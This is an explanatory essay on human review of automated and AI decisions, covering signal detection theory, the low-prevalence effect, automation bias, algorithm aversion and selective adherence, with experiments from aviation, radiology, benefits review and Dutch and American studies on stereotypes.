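Signal detection theory explains why the catch rate and the false override rate tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this model, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a certain level, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also leads the reviewer to override more correct outputs.

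Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates the two groups. The usual measure, *d′*, is the difference between the groups' average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer with rates of 40 and 5 per cent has a *d′* of about 1.4, and the one with rates of 40 and 1 per cent has about 2.1.

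Telling the less sensitive reviewer to be more careful about overriding would achieve little. If she raised her threshold until she wrongly overrode only 1 per cent of correct outputs, her catch rate would drop to about 17.5 per cent and the agency would have about 507 errors, still slightly more than without her. At her best possible threshold, she would catch about 8 per cent of the errors and the agency would have about 485, a net reduction of about 15 after she had read 10,000 files.

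She can do much better only by telling wrong outputs from right ones more accurately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists obstacles that can stop overseers from detecting the relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Automation bias can also lower the catch rate.

### Why people miss rare errors

Sensitivity and threshold can both change with how often errors occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

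In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening. They spread them over nine months so that only about 1 per cent of all cases showed cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal screening, so those seven were visible enough to detect. False alarms rose from 20 per cent in normal screening to 27 per cent in the single session, though that difference could be due to chance.

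The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only thing that had changed. Still, Evans and colleagues think a shift in the decision threshold explains the pattern best, and they call such a shift probably sensible in most of life. A reviewer who wants the fewest errors overall, and counts misses and false alarms equally, should demand stronger evidence when the machine's errors are rare, and will then miss a larger share of them. This stops being sensible when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in breast screening, where a false alarm leads to another examination but a missed cancer may go untreated.

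How often each kind of error occurs also matters. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The benefits model might be wrong about 5 per cent of claims but misclassify a family loan as earnings in only one claim in a thousand, so an official who is used to finding errors may never have seen that kind.

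More time alone may not solve the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that the low-prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. One explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

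*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All of these experiments also involve looking for something in a picture. A wrong benefit recommendation has no typical appearance, and reading a file takes reasoning as well as searching, so the percentages may not apply to officials reviewing files. The effect probably still runs in the same direction, since an official who has confirmed forty correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

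### Information the model lacks

Before the reviewer opens a file, there is a 5 per cent chance that the output is wrong. An override is more likely to help than to harm only if something in the file raises that chance above 50 per cent. To do so, the evidence must be more than 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, the same break-even ratio as before. If an unusually large deposit appears in 30 per cent of the files that the model gets wrong and 6 per cent of those it gets right, finding one raises the chance of an error only to about 21 per cent. A reviewer who overrode every such claim would usually be mistaken. The sister's letter about the loan, which the model never used, is much stronger evidence.

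If the reviewer sees only the data that the model saw, and the model has already made the best possible use of them, then on those data its decision is never more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong, and her overrides will add more errors than they remove. Real models don't make perfect use of their data, so an official can sometimes spot a mistake. But then she has to be better than the model at interpreting the same facts, and the agency probably bought the model because it doubted that she was. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also points out this irony.

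Sometimes the missing information isn't in the file. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a language model could detect a wage a caseworker had copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed. In the simulation, checking AI flags alone quickly brings California's error rate below 6 per cent, while Massachusetts runs out of detectable errors before reaching that level. Between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions get below 6 per cent this way, depending on which errors the AI can detect. State auditors find undisclosed income because they interview recipients again and collect new information, which a reviewer can't do in three minutes with the original file.

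Lawyers have a similar problem when an AI draft leaves out an important precedent. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a reviewer may already know what should be there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

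### Experiments with people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, which the researchers converted to Hedges' *g*, a measure of the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

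People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A vendor can therefore truthfully claim that officials decide better with its tool, even if the tool would have made fewer errors without them. To judge whether review works as a safeguard, an agency has to compare the reviewed decisions with the model's own.

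The average conceals large differences. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in both, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
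| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made so many mistakes that the break-even ratio in both tasks was only 2.7, but the people judging hotel reviews still fell short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This hypothesis fits the idea that a reviewer must bring something the model lacks.

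The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose from fixed options, as a benefits official does. They gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as text or images, though that gain was not statistically significant. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference overall.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, so the averages can't predict how a particular office will perform. Many experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided they prevent rare but very serious errors.

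A later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and not the simpler predictive models that produce most risk scores. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. Still, the pattern is the same in both syntheses, which share almost no studies.

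Both analyses suggest that dividing the work between people and the AI might improve results. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the later analysis, studies with some division of labour had better results, but they may also have differed in other ways. A benefits agency could try this by having the program add up a claimant's income and an official decide only whether a disputed deposit counts towards it.

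## Automation bias: why people follow a wrong output

Automation bias, or undue reliance on an automated output, can lead a reviewer to ignore contrary evidence or fail to look for it. Much of the early research comes from aviation, where pilots could check the computer against their instruments.

### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag. If the model flagged only suspicious claims, for example, an official might overlook an obvious mistake in an unflagged claim. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output without checking the other evidence, or despite that evidence. The benefits official would do this by stopping payments to the woman with the March deposit because the model recommended it, although her file held the letter about the loan.

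Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students for both errors on a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. The students faced 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

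Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 events, a wrong one for six, and none for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event, so both figures understate the misses. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. A glance at the gauges or map would have shown each mistake.

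Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors but got wrong about five of the 88 events it had handled correctly, so their judgement added less than one correct response in 100.

Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

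In desk review, as in these experiments, a person has a recommendation and separate evidence, and must decide whether to look at the evidence. The official's job is easier in some ways, because she has no joystick to hold steady and a claim does not disappear after ten seconds, as the gauge warnings did. But the students' evidence was in plain view and always right, while hers may be a letter near the back of a file, from a relative who could be lying. The aid was also wrong or missing for 12 per cent of events, compared with 5 per cent of claims for the benefits model. The figures of 41 and 65 per cent are therefore poor estimates for a benefits office, though they show that people can overlook plain evidence even after a warning.

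### Not looking, or looking and not believing

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. An official with the weak form stops the benefit without reading the sister's letter, while one with the strong form stops it even after reading the letter.

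Skitka tested which of these explains commission errors. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. Stories about a car and a nuclear power station gave the same result, with one exception. Students leaned towards the source that recommended action when doing nothing looked dangerous or acting carried little risk.

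Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they showed. The stories were much simpler than a case file, though, because they stated the contrary evidence in a sentence and its reliability as a percentage. When evidence needs interpretation, a recommendation may also change how a person interprets it.

### Why people lean on the output

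In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven concerned healthcare and only three public administration. They searched for research on over-reliance and related biases, so their review is better evidence of what causes automation bias than of how common it is.

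People may follow an output to save effort, since checking it takes work. This explanation is the closest to Simon's bounded rationality. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. In one of the 35 studies in their own review, on selecting job applicants, people who examined the recommendations more thoroughly also made more accurate decisions. The flight simulator study complicates this explanation because it showed no sign of saved effort. Students with the aid found the work just as difficult as the others did, and were no better at following the target with the joystick.

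People may also follow a wrong output because they believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. Romeo and Conti describe a financial game in which players had information about their partner's past behaviour but still followed advice labelled as coming from AI when it contradicted that information. But people can rely too much on a system even when they don't overestimate its quality. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. In another study in Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than other advice, but still relied on it. An agency therefore learns little about its officials' behaviour by asking them whether they trust the software.

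Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. An official who sees a risk score of 85 before opening the file may settle on a high estimate even if she tries to judge for herself. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people who saw the AI's assessment before making their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision, although they resisted it better in tasks that required more reasoning. Unlike saving effort, anchoring can affect someone who reads the whole file.

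Attention also falls when failures are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens. This problem is separate from the shift in decision threshold that may explain the missed cancers in breast screening, because an inattentive reviewer takes in less evidence whatever her threshold. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on such lapses and found them mainly where other tasks competed for a person's attention. The lapses affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome them. An official who also answers the telephone and has a daily target faces similar competing demands.

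People can feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine. Psychologists have long known that people pull less hard on a rope and think of fewer ideas in a group than alone, and Skitka suspected that working with a computer could have the same effect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this only after the flights, so the correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

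Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. This result is only loosely relevant to the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. The Act requires separate confirmation, whereas Skitka's pairs shared a display and one member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve.

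Loss of skill takes longer. Bainbridge argued that operators keep their skills by using them, so an operator who only monitors the machine gradually loses the ability to take over from it. She added that many automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. In a benefits agency, the officials who assessed claims before the model arrived can recognise an unusual file. Their successors may have seen only files with a recommendation attached. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and did not measure the effect. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot test it, so most of the research on automation bias does not show what happens after officials have spent five years confirming outputs.

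### Radiologists, forecasters and physicians

A mammogram resembles a case file more than a gauge does, because two competent people can read it differently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each image a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps determine what care the patient needs next. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

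The radiologists usually chose the right category when the suggestion was right and a wrong one when it was wrong. The last column of the table shows how many of the 40 test images each group would get wrong at these rates.

| Who decides | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors in 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 12 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
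| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Only the very experienced group would leave fewer errors than the suggestions alone, and the difference would be slight. These five radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Experience mattered most when the suggested category was too high, since inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow it.

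Dratsch and colleagues describe no group that read the images without suggestions. The fall from about 80 to 20 per cent therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and some radiologists might have misread the same images unaided. Other research has the same problem. Romeo and Conti report that the most common measure of automation bias is agreement with incorrect recommendations, which includes people who would have made the same mistake alone as well as those who deferred. Skitka's omission errors are stronger evidence, since the unaided students faced the same events and missed hardly any.

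Romeo and Conti find that, across the studies they reviewed, professional experience protects best against automation bias, though not completely. Confidence is a poor substitute for experience, since in a study of 30 physicians reading heart traces, it predicted accuracy only among those training in cardiology. This matters for agencies that have their newest staff review routine claims.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants did an online prediction task and chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant who was equally accurate. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the option to monitor and adjust the recommendation raised that preference by 7 percentage points.

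Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, where correction was most needed. Letting people adjust the recommendations made the algorithm more popular but the resulting decisions less accurate. An agency could easily mistake this for healthy oversight, because staff would welcome the system and regularly change its outputs. Sele and Chugunova caution that the trade-off probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and understand the data behind the recommendation. A trained official with access to the case file may well be better than an online participant at recognising which recommendations to change.

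Language models add written reasons to their recommendations, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may be harder to resist than a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

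This trial also compared good advice with partly bad advice, rather than advice with no advice. It was small, and the advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than a physician would meet with a good current model. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but reviewers would also have less reason to expect them. The result fits the finding by Biro and colleagues that physicians missed most of the mistakes in AI-drafted messages.

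### When people reject good advice

Other experiments found people too reluctant to use an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as how well applicants would do in business school, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

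Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found instead that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The researchers calculated the weight of advice by dividing the distance a person moved towards the advice by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

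The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no feedback about the algorithm's errors, whereas participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had watched it fail. Officials often resemble the first group, because they learn that they wrongly stopped a benefit only if the claimant appeals. A few publicised mistakes could put a whole office in the second group. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses may also matter. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

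The preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement rather than a stranger's. It was also weaker among experts. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. The experience that protected the oldest radiologists from bad suggestions can also make experts dismiss good ones. Reliance also varied with knowledge of AI in a study that Romeo and Conti describe. People who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced.

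In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. The increase of 7 percentage points in Sele and Chugunova's study is consistent with this. But people who can change an output may do so for reasons unrelated to its quality. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes some harmful interventions to people's need to contribute. An official who has confirmed thirty recommendations in a row may override the next one partly to feel that she is doing something.

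Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, and aversion raises the false override rate. A single office can suffer from both, since the same official may accept a wrong recommendation in one case and change a right one in another. Evidence of aversion therefore does not refute evidence of automation bias. However, automation bias does not appear in every experiment that tests for it. Romeo and Conti count three studies without it, including the Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc.

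### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Following a system that is usually right is not in itself a bias. If an official knows nothing that counts against an output, accepting it gives her the best chance of a correct decision. In Skitka's study, students with an aid made striking mistakes on 12 events but still outscored students without one.

Reliance becomes undue in two situations. One is that the official has evidence strong enough to make the output more likely wrong than right, and follows it anyway. The other is that she does not look for evidence when looking would have been worth the trouble. The second is harder to judge because it depends on the cost of checking. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the harm of leaving it uncorrected and *c* the cost of the check. Ignoring false overrides, checking is worthwhile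 if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, *p* × *q* is 0.02, so one check in fifty corrects an error. At nine minutes a check, correcting one error takes a working day of seven and a half hours. Whether the correction is worth a day's work depends on *L*.

The calculation also shows why a shortcut can be sensible for the official but bad for the public. Checking takes effort and makes her miss targets, while most of the harm from not checking falls on the claimant. An official who considers only the consequences for herself will check too little even if she knows the model's exact error rate and doesn't overestimate computers, and better training about automation bias would not change her reasons.

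*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* suggests that the weak form of the bias is plausibly a kind of negligence, because the person had the contrary evidence within easy reach. That charge is fair if an official ignores a contradictory letter at the top of the file, but much less fair if the letter is near the back and she has nine minutes to review the file.

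## Selective adherence: experiments on advice that fits a stereotype

An official who has no time to read the whole file will miss the letter at the back, whoever the claimant is. Other mistakes, such as those caused by selective adherence, mostly affect particular groups. An official with this bias might question a recommendation to stop one woman's benefit but accept the same recommendation, based on the same evidence, for a woman with a foreign surname.

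### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is thinking steered by a conclusion that the person already holds or prefers. People who reason this way look for information that supports the conclusion, give it more weight, and find fault with whatever contradicts it. Expertise does not reliably prevent this. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), cite research on psychiatrists who stuck to wrong preliminary diagnoses. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite studies in which public decision-makers reasoned in a similar way even about performance figures, which might seem to leave little room for interpretation.

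Automation bias, the tendency to defer to computers, predicts that officials will follow advice from a program more often than the same advice from a person, whoever the claimant is. Selective adherence, which involves reasoning from stereotypes, predicts that they will follow advice against a member of a distrusted group more often than the same advice against anyone else, whether it comes from a program or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also predicted that the stereotype effect would be stronger with an algorithm. People may feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge, and a score that looks neutral can seem to justify a prejudice they would otherwise hesitate to act on.

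Selective adherence can produce unequal results even if the model is equally accurate for every group. Suppose the benefits model recommends stopping 1,000 claims from the majority population and 1,000 from a minority, and is wrong about 50 in each group. If officials correct 40 per cent of the errors about the majority and 20 per cent of those about the minority, 30 majority claimants and 40 minority claimants wrongly lose their benefit. An agency that measured only its overall catch rate, 30 per cent, would not notice the difference.

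### Choosing between three teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their experiments on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who had a good record and reputation but lost her job because of an algorithm's score. They set the decision in a Dutch high school. School boards in the Netherlands include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens can face such decisions.

Participants acted as board members deciding which of three teachers on trial contracts not to keep on. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score of 4, 6 or 8 out of 10, said to predict future performance with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had.

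The score and the written evaluation always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the negative evaluation. A participant who dismissed the teacher with the 4 therefore followed the score over the written evaluation. The comparison with consultants improved on earlier research, which had mostly compared algorithmic advice with no advice and so couldn't show whether people were reacting to the algorithm or just to a number from an apparent authority.

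In study 1, which 605 citizens completed in February 2020, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent followed the consultants'. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation. In study 2, which 904 citizens completed a month later, 10.8 per cent followed the algorithm and 9.5 per cent followed the consultants, and the difference was again not significant.

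Study 2 also tested whether participants followed the score more often when it fitted a stereotype. For some participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames, while for others the teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 per cent when it counted against a teacher with a typical Dutch surname, an odds ratio of 1.5.

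Study 3, in February 2021, involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies. They were less likely to follow the algorithm (4.8 per cent) than the consultants (8.6 per cent), an odds ratio of 0.54. The earlier stereotype effect reversed. Among the 1,203 participants of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent against the Dutch one.

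The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent followed the score in each version of studies 2 and 3.

| Study and source of the score | Against a Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Against a Dutch teacher | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (citizens), algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | +1.0 |
| Study 2 (citizens), consultants | 12.9% | 6.2% | +6.7 |
| Study 3 (civil servants), algorithm | 2.7% | 5.9% | −3.2 |
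| Study 3 (civil servants), consultants | 7.1% | 10.7% | −3.6 |

### How far the Dutch results go

Participants followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates, which suggests that they did not defer more to the machine. The comparison cannot rule out that they relied too much on both, or that they had a small preference for the machine. With studies 1 and 2 combined, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 1.48. At the upper end, nearly 15 per cent of people would follow an algorithm where 10.5 per cent follow a consultant.

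Still, most participants overrode the score whatever its source, so they do not seem to have deferred to it blindly. We cannot tell whether they were right to override it, because the story has no correct answer. The experiment therefore yields neither a catch rate nor a false override rate. But someone who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a good reason to follow the score, and by that standard participants may have relied on it too little.

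The table of teachers also put the contrary evidence a few centimetres from the score, so the Dutch participants could hardly miss it. Skitka's students in the flight simulator, by contrast, mostly went wrong by failing to look at the gauges. The Dutch participants' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an official would act if the contrary evidence had to be searched for in a file.

The evidence for a stereotype effect in study 2 is thin. The percentages correspond to about 47 of 383 participants who followed the score against El Amrani and 35 of 409 who followed it against a Dutch teacher. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is .04 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and .083 on a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. The one-sided test is legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc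 registered their prediction in advance. But the result in study 3 was the opposite, with a two-sided probability of .02, so the effect could go the other way.

Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In the algorithm group the difference was one percentage point, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −5 to +7 points. That group alone therefore provides almost no evidence of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence persists when an algorithm replaces a human adviser, because the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .147). That is a reasonable reading of the combined data, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish the effect in each group. The results did not support the prediction that algorithms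 would make the bias worse.

Another problem is that the Moroccan surname always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score, and every participant saw the scores. Some participants may have been more willing to dismiss El Amrani whatever her score, which would be plain discrimination rather than selective use of advice. A version without scores, or one in which El Amrani had the 8, could have separated the two. The teacher would lose her job either way, but changing how officials see a score will not help if the prejudice does not depend on it.

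Study 3 differed from the earlier studies in two ways, because it tested civil servants instead of citizens and took place just after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had used nationality to help select families for fraud checks. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of government algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They doubt that training alone had freed them of prejudice, since other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials. They also accept that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel linked to the government.

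The scandal may also explain why civil servants distrusted the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, not a significant difference. But the gap is in the same direction as in the whole sample, and a smaller group is less likely to show a significant result. People may also be wary of algorithms without any scandal. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports that people judged identical assessments less favourably when told an algorithm had made them. The citizens in studies 1 and 2 showed no such reluctance, so the scandal remains a plausible explanation for at least part of the result.

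None of the participants had a queue of other cases, a manager waiting for the result or a real teacher to face afterwards. These omissions could distort the findings in either direction. A hurried official may rely on the score, or on a stereotype, more than someone with one short table to study, while an official who expects an appeal may take more care. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that surveys often fail to detect discrimination because people are careful about how they answer, so any effect that does appear deserves attention. They also expect that deference to algorithms could grow as officials gain experience of systems that usually work.

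While their paper on the original experiment was still under review, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a replication to test whether accountability weakens the bias. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they planned to randomly assign some participants to what psychologists call pre-decisional accountability, which means they would know before deciding that they would have to answer for the decision. The abstract gives the design but no results.

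### Risk scores and race

Researchers can measure how far a score changes people's judgement by showing the same cases to people with and without it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, did this with 554 American online workers. Each worker read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The defendants were real, the researchers knew their outcomes, and workers earned a larger bonus for more accurate estimates. Half the workers also saw a prediction from a model trained on similar cases. The model used age, type of offence and criminal history but not race, which the workers could see in the profile.

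For each defendant, Green and Chen adapted the weight of advice to compare the two groups, and calculated the score's influence as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *c* is the average estimate of workers without the score, *t* is the average estimate of workers with it, and *r* is the score itself. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = .02). People were therefore more willing to accept a higher score for a Black defendant than for a white one, as selective adherence predicts.

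The difference in the estimates themselves was small. Scores above the unaided estimate raised it by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, the averages were 7.7 and 6.4 points and the gap was clearly significant. But many of those predictions concerned the same defendant, so they are not fully independent.

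Workers also went above the score for 30.0 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0 per cent of those about white defendants, and below it for 29.2 and 37.2 per cent respectively. Once Green and Chen controlled for age, offence and criminal record, however, race no longer had a significant association with these departures. Workers were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions that the model had already counted, and Black defendants had more of them on average. Hiding a defendant's race from the reviewer would not prevent this double counting.

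The score did make the workers more accurate, closing about 59 per cent of the gap between unaided workers and the model for each race. They still did worse than the model alone. They wrongly predicted a violation for 14.8 per cent of the defendants who had none, compared with 10.1 per cent for the model and 17.7 per cent for unaided workers. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the model's accuracy and fairness bore no significant relation to how accurate or fair it had been on the cases they saw. Reviewers who can't recognise when a model is treating two groups differently are unlikely to correct it.

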